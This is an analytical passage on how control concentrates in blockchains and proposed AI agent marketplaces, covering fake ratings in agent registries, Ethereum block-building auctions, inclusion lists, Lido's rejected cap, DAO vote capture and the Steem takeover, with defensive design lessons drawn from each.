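
The other idea is to raise *k* to 1,000, which would halve the cap. An operator with ten full pools could respond by opening ten more, so this change alone would probably do little. In a poll, 23 pools had voted against the increase and 17 for it by 6 October 2026, according to DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time*.

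An agent network that copied the pledge bonus would depend on buyers noticing small differences between sellers. If most buyers accept the agent their software suggests, they will probably react to those differences even less than Cardano's delegators did.

### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

Registering or rating an agent in the ERC-8004 registries costs only a transaction fee. The table compares what Xiong and colleagues found in these registries on each of the three blockchains up to May 2026. The number of agents has grown quickly since then, and *AgentValve* cites more than 550,000 by October.

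| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gini coefficient of ownership | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
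| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a link to a registration file, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of all agents there. Few agents had a valid file, and even those had only declared a service, which may not have worked.

The low Gini coefficient on BNB Smart Chain is weak evidence of independent owners, because a single owner can also spread holdings evenly across many wallets. Among the agents there with a usable description, 85% used one of two templates.

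The flagged ratings came from wallets with a shared source of funds. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Few reviewers seem to have been customers. On Base, only 6.2% had ever sent a payment of the type agents commonly use. One reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

The scores would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. Some reviewers used the label "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures, so a simple average could mix dollar amounts with marks.

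The amounts at risk are small so far. The median agent on Base for which the study could identify payments had received $0.70 in total. But that is 259 times the cost of the single fake rating that would lift a typical agent's score above 90, and a rating doesn't cost more when an agent handles larger sums.

Xiong and colleagues recommend six repairs:

1. Define one standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide inactive agents from searches.
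2. Give each type of rating a fixed unit and range.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or an average that drops extreme values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or a confirmed task, or at least show which ratings do.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating was false.
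6. Limit influence per owner instead of per wallet, grouping wallets by their source of funds or by a verified identity.

They didn't build or test these repairs, and some would fail without the others. A median resists a few extreme ratings but fails once attackers write half of all ratings, and flagged reviewers already wrote more than 90% on two of the three chains. Requiring payment wouldn't stop an owner from hiring its own agent through a second wallet, because the owner would get the money back, minus fees. Tracing funds would catch careless attackers, but others could fund each wallet from a different source. The sixth repair would be the most valuable if the network had a reliable way to identify owners.

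### Limiting losses through links of trust

*AgentValve* describes a payment system that limits how much honest agents can lose to all the fake ones combined, without having to identify which agents are fake.

Each agent can link to another and trust it with up to a fixed amount of money, called the link's capacity. Buyers can pay strangers only through a chain of these links. Suppose honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of 10, to agents run by an attacker. The attacker can create thousands of identities that trust each other up to 1,000, but every payment from an honest agent to any of them still has to cross one of those two links. Honest agents can therefore have no more than 20 at risk at any moment.

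A payment works as follows:

1. The buyer's software finds one or more chains of links to the seller.
2. A program on the blockchain checks that every link has enough free capacity. It then pays the seller and reserves the capacity, so that no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer reports good work, the program frees the capacity and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct link to the seller. If the buyer reports bad work, the reserved capacity is gone for good. If the buyer reports nothing before the deadline, the program frees the capacity and changes nothing else.

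The buyer gets no refund for bad work, but the attacker loses the trust it used. A new seller can get its first capacity from a "trust root", an agent that the system assumes to be honest, by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount. An attacker that spends $100 on fees gets $100 of capacity from the roots, whether it registers one agent or a thousand.

Hostile buyers could use false complaints to try to destroy capacity between honest agents. They first have to buy from honest sellers and report good work, which links them to the honest part of the network. If a chain may have at most *H* links, the damage is at most *H* − 1 times what the attackers have paid honest agents. With *H* = 10, attackers could destroy up to $9 of capacity for each dollar they paid.

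In the tests, the amount at risk was the same with 10,000 fake identities as with 1. It grew 10,000-fold under two simpler rules, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up the value of reported jobs. The tests placed all the fake identities behind a fixed set of links, so they confirm that the software enforces the limit, but not that honest agents would extend trust wisely.

It was less certain whether honest buyers could still make their payments. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from real Ethereum transfers between January and August 2026, then tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each.

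| Network | Longest chain allowed | Chains per payment | Payments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 1,055 agents | 2 links | 1 | 13% |
| Real, 1,055 agents | 6 links | 4 | 41% |
| Real, 1,055 agents | 10 links | 8 | 50% |
| Simulated, 8,192 agents | 6 links | 4 | 85% |
| Simulated, 8,192 agents | 10 links | 8 | 100% |

In the real network, 44% of the payments couldn't be made through a chain of any length because the links had too little capacity. The simulated network was much better connected, with six links from every agent, and nobody knows whether a real market would come to look like it. A payment over a direct link would cost 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is acceptable for a contract review but too much for tasks worth a few cents.

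The limit also applies only at any one moment, so a seller's customers can lose more than that over time. A seller that does ten honest $10 jobs gains $100 of trust and can then cheat its customers out of that amount. If buyers don't notice the bad work before the deadline, the program frees the capacity and the seller can cheat again. This is a serious weakness when only an expert can judge the work. Buyers can also block others by reserving capacity and never reporting.

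Bazaar had earlier used the same idea against fraud in online marketplaces, and SumUp had used it to limit the influence of fake voters. A designer could therefore use trust links for voting weight as well as payments. In either case, the designer would need to watch the trust roots closely, because whoever controls them decides where trust starts.

### Identity checks and the power of the issuer

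Douceur's proof doesn't apply when a central authority vouches for identities, and proof of personhood is one way to do this. It confirms that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example through a biometric scan, an in-person ceremony or vouching by existing members.

An AI agent can't pass such a check, but its owner can. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to its owner's credential, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. If an owner's 88 agents all praised the same seller, the network could count them as one opinion. In the splitting example, the large holder would stay at 9% under the cap unless it used other people's credentials. It would need five of them to pass one third.

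*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a design that separates human owners from their agents, and gives a proof that the design resists Sybil attacks and impersonation under stated cryptographic assumptions. Cryptography can make a credential very hard to forge, but it can't stop people from renting out real ones, so the Sybil cost becomes the rental price. If people will lend their credentials for $50, the large holder needs only $250.

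*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) points out that after a one-time check, an attacker can keep many identities active with little extra effort. It proposes repeated tasks that a person must complete within a time limit, so that every identity requires ongoing human effort. The total effort may still be small. If each identity needs two minutes of work a week, a thousand need about 33 hours, less than one full-time job. The tasks must also be ones AI models can't do, and models increasingly pass the tests that websites use to keep bots out.

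Many agents will belong to companies, and personhood checks don't settle whether a firm with 5,000 employees should have one vote or 5,000. A network could check company registrations instead, but it would then have to look for shell companies with a common owner. No identity check would reveal that agents with different owners share a base model and its mistakes.

The greatest danger is the issuer. It can censor members by refusing or withdrawing their credentials, and it can issue credentials to people who don't exist. In a network of 100 verified owners with one vote each, an issuer that adds 51 fictitious owners controls just over a third of the votes. The Nakamoto coefficient for the identity layer would be 1, no matter how evenly the votes are spread.

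Using several issuers can reduce this risk, depending on how many must approve each applicant. If approval from any one of three is enough, applicants can get in through the least careful issuer. If all three must approve, any one of them can shut an applicant out. If two of three must approve, a single dishonest issuer can neither admit fictitious people nor exclude real ones. This works only if the issuers are independent and can recognize an applicant who has already enrolled under another name.

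To spot such duplicates, the issuers have to compare personal data, which creates the kind of target list Harding warned about. Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it, could at least hide owners' identities from other members. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard called ERC-8126 that uses these proofs when agents register. But of the 13 Ethereum standards the researchers found that deal directly with AI agents, only 2 were final.

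A network that launches before such tools mature could require identity checks only for voting on the rules, where a few fake members can do the most damage, and let unverified agents trade within small trust limits.

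## Limiting what a dominant party can do

Designers use reward caps and identity checks to keep control from concentrating, but large participants often get around them. Designers can also assume that a few parties will become large and limit what those parties can do. Ethereum and Bitcoin have tried several such limits since 2022, with mixed results. The most widely adopted one helped small validators but moved the concentration to another part of the system.

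### Why Ethereum's validators auction their blocks

A validator can make a lot of money by choosing and ordering the transactions in its block. This income is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Suppose a user places a large order for a token, which will push up its price. A validator that sees the order can buy the token first and sell it after the user's purchase goes through. Traders call this a sandwich attack. Some MEV is harmless, such as the profit from evening out prices between two exchanges.

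Finding these opportunities takes fast servers and specialized software. A company with thousands of validators can spread the cost across all of them, so it pays less per validator than a person who runs only one. If every validator built its own blocks, large operators would earn more per coin staked and could reinvest the difference.

Ethereum's developers therefore separated building a block from proposing it. Most validators run a program called MEV-Boost, which auctions the right to build their block:

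1. Users send their transactions to a public waiting area or privately to a builder. Traders known as searchers look for profitable opportunities and send builders bundles of transactions in a fixed order.
2. Builders put together complete blocks, and each offers the validator a payment.
3. Relays, which both sides have to trust, check the blocks and pass the highest bid to the validator with only a short summary of the block.
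4. The validator signs the summary without seeing the transactions, so it can't copy the builder's trades.
5. The relay releases the full block, and the validator receives the payment.

A person with one validator gets the same kind of offer as an exchange with thousands. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (Yang, Öz and colleagues, 2026) points out that validators can earn MEV this way whatever their resources. They can still earn somewhat more by moving closer to the builders and relays.

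Within two months of Ethereum's switch to proof of stake in September 2022, validators were using the system for more than 85% of blocks, according to *The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026). Validators also receive most of the money. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) calculates that validators have received $1.36 billion from these auctions since the start of 2024, while builders kept $404 million, which gives validators about 77% of the total.

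### How a few builders took over

The market for building blocks became concentrated within about a year.

| Period | Largest builders | Combined share of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None above 20% | |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Beaverbuild, rsync, Titan | about 80% |
| September 2024 | Titan, Beaverbuild | 87.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Titan, BuilderNet | 80.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Titan, BuilderNet, Quasar | 96.0% |

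*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for 2022 and September 2024. The 2026 figures come from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, which covers about 7,050 blocks, roughly a day's worth. Titan built 50.6% of them, BuilderNet 29.9% and Quasar 15.5%. Talos' *State of the Network 356* gives Titan a slightly lower share, 47.6%. The HHI for Rated's figures is about 3,700, more than twice the 1,491 for Bitcoin's mining pools.

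One reason for the concentration is that the auction rewards builders for exploiting users. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a block with room for three transactions. Four users offer fees of 30, 20, 15 and 5. An honest builder takes the three highest fees, for a total of 65. Another builder can make 50 by attacking the user who offered 5. It includes its own attack, that user's transaction and the one paying 30, for a total of 85. It can then outbid the honest builder and still profit.

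Builders also need transactions that their competitors don't have. If everyone sees the same transactions, competition pushes bids up to nearly the transactions' full value and leaves builders almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found 75 sources that sent their transactions mainly to particular builders between September 2023 and August 2025. These sources provided 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. Traders prefer to send such transactions to builders that win often, because the trades are then more likely to go through in time, so a new builder has trouble getting the exclusive transactions it needs to win blocks.

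Some builders get around this by overpaying. Around September 2025, builders paid validators more than the block was worth for 70% to 82% of blocks. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that Titan once overpaid heavily to gain market share but no longer needs to.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles led to the concentration. Large builders benefit from their size, competitors can't see the same transactions, and entering the market is expensive. The largest builders' shares once rose and fell with their exclusive income, but that link later weakened, which suggests they could keep their lead without it.

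Rosenmayr and Samadi, whose firm invests in Titan's parent company, reply that no builder has a permanent hold on the market because traders can leave at any time. They have good evidence that traders switch builders, but in the most important case the switch strengthened the largest builder.

### A shared builder that helped its competitor

In mid-2025, Beaverbuild and Titan each had about 40% of the block-building market. Beaverbuild then gave up its own builder and joined BuilderNet, a project whose operators share transactions inside protected hardware. The aim was to spread block building among several operators without any of them losing access to valuable transactions.

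Many of Beaverbuild's best customers did not commit to BuilderNet. The trading service Maestro used BuilderNet for a while and then moved to Titan. The trader that pays the most in fees used to work only with Beaverbuild but now sends transactions to nearly all the large builders. By August 2026, Titan built about half the blocks but had 80% to 85% of builder surplus, the money left after paying validators. That share overstates Titan's profit because builders later refund part of the surplus to traders.

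Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute the move to poorer service. BuilderNet's operators had to run standard software, which made it hard to offer traders custom features, and the protected hardware may have made them slower. BuilderNet still had about 25% of the market in early 2026, according to *Boost+* (2026), which proposes a different kind of auction. But one of its operators, Flashbots, has recently accounted for most of the money that builders lose by overpaying.

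Validators may also be earning less because of the weaker competition. Since 2024, builder surplus has averaged 29% of what validators received from the auctions, but it exceeded 35% in many weeks of 2026.

### What a dominant builder can and can't do

A builder that produces half the blocks has much less power than a group of validators with half the stake. The builder can leave a transaction out of its own blocks, but it can't stop another builder from including it.

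Suppose Titan, BuilderNet and Quasar all refused a transaction. In 2025, 8.7% of blocks did not come through relays, as Spiesberger, Beyer and Hartenstein (2026), in *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism*, report. If those blocks and the remaining builders accepted the transaction, its chance of getting into any given block would be

0.087 + 0.913 × 0.04 = 12.4%.

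The transaction would have to wait about eight blocks on average, or just over a minute and a half, and would have about a 4% chance of waiting longer than five minutes. That delay hardly matters for an ordinary payment, but it could be as bad as a refusal for the last bid in an auction, or for a borrower trying to add collateral before a lender seizes what they have already pledged.

This estimate depends on the small share of blocks that validators still build themselves. If they stopped, the chance per block would fall to 4% and the average wait would rise to five minutes. An alternative can therefore be an important protection even if few people use it.

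### Relays and US sanctions

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' money to hide where it came from. Some relays responded by refusing blocks that contained transactions with sanctioned addresses. When validators adopted MEV-Boost the following month, these relays could screen transactions across the network, and by late 2022 they carried most of Ethereum's blocks.

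The censored transactions still got through, but Wang and colleagues cite a measurement that they took 85% longer on average. If a group with a majority of the stake had refused to build on blocks containing these transactions, it would have kept them out permanently, but no group did this.

The share of relayed blocks that came from filtering relays later fell to around 30%, according to *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026), a post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells access to blockchains. BlockEden.xyz attributes the fall to competition. A relay that filters has to turn away some transactions and their fees, so its best bid may be lower than a competitor's. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, an analysis published on Flashbots' forum, reports that the relay with the largest market share did not filter.

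But the reason for filtering also went away in 2025, when the US lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash, which Spiesberger and colleagues describe as the only sanctioned service in active use. It is therefore hard to know how well competition would limit filtering under a stricter or longer-lasting order. Competition also doesn't help if someone pays more to keep a transaction out than its sender pays to get it in.

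### Moving the auction into Ethereum's own rules

EIP-7732, a proposed change to Ethereum's protocol, would run the block auction without relays. Builders would send their bids through the protocol, the validator would commit to one, and the winning builder would then publish the block. The protocol would make that builder pay the validator even if the builder failed to publish the block. Neither side would have to trust a relay, and no relay could block a transaction.

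The change is not yet live. It is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which has been running on the Sepolia test network since 6 October 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*. In late October, the foundation postponed the next test, on the Hoodi network. That test is now set for 15 December, and developers have not yet chosen a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

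Wang and colleagues warn that the change could strengthen large builders. They simulated 100 users, 50 builders and 50 validators over 1,000 blocks. In 97% of the auctions, the builder with the most valuable block won. The Gini coefficient was 0.84 for builders' profits, compared with 0.17 for validators' income without an auction. When builders also staked their profits, they earned money from both building and validating, and those that attacked users grew faster than those that did not.

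This is a fair warning about auctions in general, but it doesn't show that EIP-7732 would be worse than the current system. Wang and colleagues compared EIP-7732 with a network where validators build their own blocks, but validators build less than a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that way today. MEV-Boost already uses the same type of auction. The builders in the simulation also shared only about 5% of each block's value, so the high Gini coefficient measures an unequal division of a small amount.

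The change would therefore remove the relays' power but probably leave the builders' power largely unchanged. As Spiesberger and colleagues also point out, builders would still choose the transactions and validators would still sign without seeing them.

### Making builders include transactions

Another proposal, EIP-7805, would limit the builders directly. Its name is FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7805*, describe the procedure:

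1. The protocol picks a committee of validators for each slot. Each member lists transactions it can see in the public waiting area and sends the list to the network.
2. The other validators store and forward the lists.
3. Whoever builds the next block has to include the listed transactions, though it may leave some out if the block is full.
4. Validators refuse to vote for a block that ignores the lists.

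Builders could still choose the order of transactions and add their own, so they would keep most of their income. But a single honest committee member could get a transaction onto a list.

FOCIL is further from launch than EIP-7732. Developers moved it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to make that upgrade smaller, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026). They later chose it as the main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá. The first developer test network, with committees of 16, had a target date of 31 August 2026. Developers expect Hegotá to reach the main network in the second quarter of 2027 but have not confirmed a date.

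Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that 16 members are enough. They examined the 1.1 million validators that proposed a block in 2025, and excluded any that had used MEV-Boost or shared an account with one that had. At most 1.55% were left, and they treat these as the only validators that would reliably turn down a bribe. The chance that a committee of 16 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9845^16 ≈ 22%.

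A committee of 128 would raise the chance to 86%, but each member would then have less influence over the block.

The 22% applies to a single block. A transaction that misses one committee gets another chance 12 seconds later, so over ten blocks, or two minutes, the probability that at least one committee has an honest member rises to about 92%. Even under this pessimistic assumption, FOCIL would prevent long-term censorship, but it would protect urgent transactions much less reliably.

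The 1.55% may also be too low. Ethereum validators normally sell their blocks to the highest bidder, and one that does so might still submit an honest list, especially if its software creates the list automatically. An attacker would have to make deals with 16 new members every 12 seconds, or 115,200 a day. That would cost $115,200 a day at one dollar each, but only about $1,150 at one cent each. The cost of the attack depends on the price validators would accept for their place, which nobody has measured.

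Some alternatives are designed to make honesty profitable. Spiesberger and colleagues describe one in which a builder may leave out a transaction that pays enough to be included, but only if the builder publicly discloses the omission. A committee checks the disclosures, and a builder that hides an omission loses its reward for the block. Because the committee only checks and doesn't decide, it can be much larger.

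### Lido's rejected cap

Lido stakes its customers' ether through operators it selects. In return, customers receive a token, stETH, which they can sell or use as collateral while the ether stays staked. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on how Lido is run.

In 2022, as Lido's share of all staked ether approached a third, its members proposed limiting its growth. More than 99% of the votes cast were against the limit. Holders of LDO, Lido's voting token, had little reason to support it. Lido keeps 10% of customers' staking rewards and divides that money between its operators and its treasury. Holding its share to 22% instead of 33% would have cut that income by a third. Ethereum's other users would have gained from a safer network, but they had no vote. Opponents argued that exchanges would take the customers Lido turned away.

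Several smaller staking services later promised to stay below 22%. None was close to that size, so the promise cost them nothing.

Lido's share fell anyway, from about a third in mid-2023 to about 22% in late November 2026, its lowest since 2022, according to *¿Qué es Lido (LDO)?* (Mizuta, 2026). This post on a personal blog doesn't cite data for these figures. Mizuta says exchanges, funds and other staking services attracted most of the newly staked ether.

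A share can fall this much without any customers leaving. If Lido held 33 of 100 units of staked ether and the total grew to 150 while its holdings stayed the same, its share would fall to 22%. If a single exchange had attracted all 50 new units, it would hold a third of the total, and the network would be no safer.

Lido is still the largest provider, with about 22% of staked ether. Blocking finality takes more than one-third, so at least two providers would have to combine to do it. In 2023, Lido was close to that threshold alone. Exchanges and funds took much of the growth that Lido missed, as opponents of the cap had predicted, but that growth was split among them.

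The improvement may be smaller than these shares suggest. Several funds can use the same company to stake their ether, so fewer companies may control the stake than the number of funds implies. Lido divides its stake among many operators, while an exchange may run all its validators itself. Moving stake from Lido to an exchange of the same size could therefore leave fewer operators controlling that stake.

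Lido's members did accept a different kind of limit. Since 2025, stETH holders have been able to protect themselves by delaying or blocking harmful decisions by LDO holders. This gives some say to the people whose money is at stake, and it works however large Lido becomes. But stETH holders are Lido's customers, and they may not object to a decision that harms only the rest of Ethereum.

### Letting miners choose their own transactions

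Bitcoin's miners also leave the choice of transactions to someone else, usually their pool's operator. Stratum V2, a newer protocol for communication between pools and miners, can let miners choose for themselves. A miner runs its own Bitcoin node, picks the transactions and sends its block template to the pool. The pool checks that the template is valid and credits the miner's work as usual. OCEAN, a pool that opened in 2023, offers the same option through its own protocol.

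The miner keeps the steady income that made pools attractive, but the operator can no longer use the miner's work to censor payments. A miner with its own node can also publish any block it finds, which makes it harder for the operator to withhold blocks for selfish mining.

Few miners use this option. According to 0xB10C's estimates described earlier, the six largest groups of pools mined 96% to 99% of blocks between 2023 and early 2025. OCEAN was not among them, so it and all the other small pools together mined at most 4%. The share of blocks with miner-built templates was even lower, because OCEAN also offers ready-made templates.

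The likely reason is that miners do extra work for no extra pay, as they did in P2Pool. A miner who runs a node to prevent censorship pays the whole cost of it, while everyone who uses Bitcoin benefits.

In June 2026, Foundry and the full group of pools suspected of sharing AntPool's templates mined 57.7% of blocks. If miners with only about 14% of those pools' computing power had chosen their own transactions, the pool operators would have controlled less than half of all templates. However, even when miners choose their own transactions, a pool can reject their templates and controls their payments.

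### Applying these measures to agents

In the contract-review example described earlier, a marketplace that chose both the reviewing agent and the validators that judge it could send work to agents it favors and have validators it favors approve the results. Separating the two roles prevents this, but the record of Ethereum's builders suggests that one company could still end up assigning most of the work. The designer should therefore measure each company's share of each role separately. Buyers should also be able to hire agents directly, even if few do, for the same reason that it helps to have some validators build their own blocks.

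An inclusion list for agents is meant to ensure that judges consider every submission. Several randomly chosen agents would each list the submissions they received, and the judges would have to score every submission on any list or publish a reason for leaving it out. A judge that skipped one without giving a reason would lose its fee.

This works less well for agents than for ledgers, because anyone can check whether a transaction is in a block, but a score doesn't prove that the judge read the submission. The designer could test the judges by adding submissions of known quality. The network would also have to require a small fee or deposit for each submission, as ledgers do, or an attacker could fill the lists with junk.

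| Measure | Aim | Result so far | Counterpart in an agent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block auctions (MEV-Boost) | Let small validators earn as much per block as large ones | About nine in ten blocks use them, but three builders make about 96% of auctioned blocks | Separate the agent that assigns work from those that judge it, and measure the share of each role |
| Shared builder (BuilderNet) | Spread block building over several operators | 25% to 30% of blocks, but many valuable customers moved to Titan | A shared assignment service, which has to be as good as private ones |
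| Competition between relays | Get around relays that filter transactions | Filtering fell to about 30% of relayed blocks, partly because the US lifted sanctions | Several registries that list the same agents |
| Auctions without relays (EIP-7732) | Remove a gatekeeper | On test networks only; builders would keep their power | A program that takes bids and pays for jobs, in place of a company's server |
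| Inclusion lists (FOCIL) | Get every valid transaction into a block | In early testing, with launch expected in 2027 | Judges must score every recorded submission or explain why they left it out |
| Voluntary cap (Lido) | Keep one provider below a dangerous share | Rejected in 2022; the share later fell because competitors grew faster | Make it easy to switch providers, and don't rely on promises |
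| Veto for customers (Lido) | Stop the owners from harming customers | In force since 2025 | Let buyers and operators delay changes to the rules |
| Miner-built templates | Take the choice of transactions away from pool operators | Less than 4% of blocks up to early 2025 | Let operators choose their own tools and judges, and make this the default |

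## Preparing to recover from a takeover

The limits described so far are all rules, and anyone who can change the rules can remove them. A designer therefore has to find out who can change the rules and how quickly. Members also need a way to recover if someone uses that power against them. The best-documented case is Steem, a blockchain that a buyer took over in 44 minutes in 2020. Its members never regained control of it, but many of them copied its records and left.

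### Who can change the rules

Programs on a blockchain are normally permanent, so developers who expect to fix bugs build in a way to replace the program. Whoever holds the upgrade key can install a new version. Often several people share the key through a multi-signature wallet, which might require two of three holders to sign. Those two people could control a network with 1,000 independent validators, because the validators would run whatever version the holders installed. This kind of control was the central issue in the Covenant AI dispute.

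Bitcoin and Ethereum have no such key. Developers publish new software, and each operator decides whether to install it. A foundation may pay the developers and so influence what they write, but it can't force anyone to run the result.

Many other projects decide changes by token vote. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages software or money on a blockchain this way, and its members can delegate their votes to representatives. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 DAOs in October 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes, the two largest had at least half, and the ten largest had 98%. The votes cast on recent proposals came to only 4.3% of all tokens.

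A quorum, here the minimum number of votes for a valid result, offered little protection. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the calculation was possible, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. Another 11 DAOs had a quorum larger than all their delegated votes combined, so they could not have approved an emergency repair.

Madhwal and colleagues do not treat these figures as evidence of capture. Meeting a quorum does not guarantee winning the vote, and a large delegate may represent many people. But the pattern was already visible in 2023, when *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* found that fewer than ten participants held a majority in 17 of 21 DAOs. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reports that insiders had enough votes on average to decide alone in about 8% of 872 DAOs.

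Low turnout also makes it cheaper to buy control of a vote. If holders of 4.3% of the tokens usually vote, a buyer with 5% can outvote them all unless other holders notice in time and vote too. Attackers did something similar in July 2024 at Compound, a lending service. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced the attack to 29 addresses that had gathered more than 680,000 tokens, about twice what members suspected. The attackers' first two proposals failed, which probably made opponents careless about the third. The attackers then cast 82% of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes of voting, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

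Four of the 48 DAOs in the study have rules against such late surges. Three extend the vote if it reaches the quorum late, and the fourth, Lido, accepts only "no" votes on the last day.

Half of the 48 DAOs vote outside the blockchain, which costs voters nothing. In nearly all of these, a few keyholders carry out the result and can refuse to. The other half vote on the blockchain, where a program carries out whatever passes. Nine of them apply changes immediately, while the rest wait one to three days so that users can withdraw their money first.

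Pahari and colleagues also reviewed ten attacks by people who had bought or borrowed votes. Five failed, each time because a trusted party could block the proposal. The attack on Yuan Finance succeeded because whoever held the veto did not use it.

### How Steem changed hands in 44 minutes

Steem pays people for writing posts, mostly on a website called Steemit. Token holders elect 20 block producers, known as witnesses, and a 21st seat rotates among the runners-up. A rule change needs approval from 17 of the 21 witnesses.

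Each holder may vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the holder's full stake. This lets a united minority win every seat. Suppose one voter has 40 tokens and five groups with 20 tokens each support different candidates. The voter with 40 tokens fills all 20 seats with 29% of the stake.

The company behind the website, Steemit Inc., had mined a huge stake when the blockchain launched in 2016 and had promised never to vote with it. On 14 February 2020, the company announced its sale to Justin Sun, the founder of a competing blockchain, TRON. Sun reportedly agreed to pay just under $8 million. The deal included about 65 million tokens, between 20% and 30% of the supply by various estimates. Sun had made no promise about voting, and he planned to move Steem's token to TRON.

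The witnesses acted first, on 23 February. After planning in a private chat group, they installed an update that stopped Sun from voting with the stake and reportedly from moving it.

Sun turned to three exchanges, Huobi, Binance and his own Poloniex, which held tokens for their customers. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, the exchanges staked more than 42 million of these tokens on 2 March. A Huobi executive later said that Sun had described the witnesses as attackers and hadn't mentioned that the frozen tokens were his.

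Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, reconstructed what followed from the blockchain's records:

1. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked tokens worth $7.47 million. Together with six other accounts, they delegated their votes to a single account.
2. Over the next 8 minutes, that account voted for 20 candidates who had almost no other support. They took all 20 elected seats.
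3. In the last 9 minutes, the new witnesses reversed the freeze. Sun's own stake then voted for them too, which made them very hard to remove.

Most of these votes came from tokens that had not been used to vote before. Li, Xu and Duan (2023) found in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* that the staked share of all Steem tokens jumped from about 50% to 65% that month. A designer who counts only active voters will miss this reserve of potential votes.

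The community fought back within hours. A well-known member published a list of candidates to support, and users sent nearly 40,000 voting transactions in a day, about a hundred times the usual number. By 8 March, the community had won back 10 of the 20 seats. A change needs 17 of 21 votes, so five seats are enough to block one. The community could therefore stop Sun's witnesses from making new rules, but it could not restore the freeze.

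The exchanges began to retreat after a public backlash, as ForkLog's *Justin Sun May Lose Battle for Steemit as Exchanges Flee the Battlefield* reported on 3 March. But Steem releases staked tokens over 13 weeks, so the exchanges' votes did not disappear at once. On 16 March, Sun received another 2.6 million tokens from Binance and regained control.

### The fork to Hive

On 20 March, 18 days after the takeover, the community started a new blockchain called Hive. It was a hard fork, which *Patterns for Blockchain Data Migration* (2019) describes as a way to carry records over at a chosen block number. Members kept their accounts, posts and balances, but the developers left out the stake that Sun had bought. Within weeks, Hive's market value was about three times Steem's.

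The fork treated some users unfairly. Its organizers also withheld new tokens from people who had voted for Sun's witnesses, many of them Korean users. Members who moved to Hive still owned tokens on Steem, which the new witnesses controlled. In April, the witnesses froze eight accounts holding $3.2 million, and in May they removed tokens worth about $5 million from 65 accounts.

A freeze can also work. In December 2021, the company that had launched EOS planned to transfer about 6% of the token supply to another firm. The elected block producers cut off the company's access to the tokens, and no takeover followed.

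### GHash.io and the 51% line

In January 2014, the mining pool GHash.io approached half of the Bitcoin network's computing power, and some miners left the pool in response. According to Cryptonewz (2014), the pool's owner promised never to cross 51%. It offered to temporarily turn away new independent miners and to let customers use its machines in other pools.

The GHash pool crossed 51% of Bitcoin's hashrate in mid-June anyway. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) reports that Bitcoin's price fell by up to 11% in 12 hours before recovering, but that observers saw no suspicious activity.

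Commentators disagreed about how much harm the pool could have done. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) argued that a majority miner could rewrite the rules, for example by awarding itself a million new coins. Hacking Distributed (2014) described only the powers covered earlier, such as shutting out chosen payments, and added that the pool could use them to demand higher fees. The narrower view is more convincing, because other computers would refuse a block with a million extra coins no matter who had mined it.

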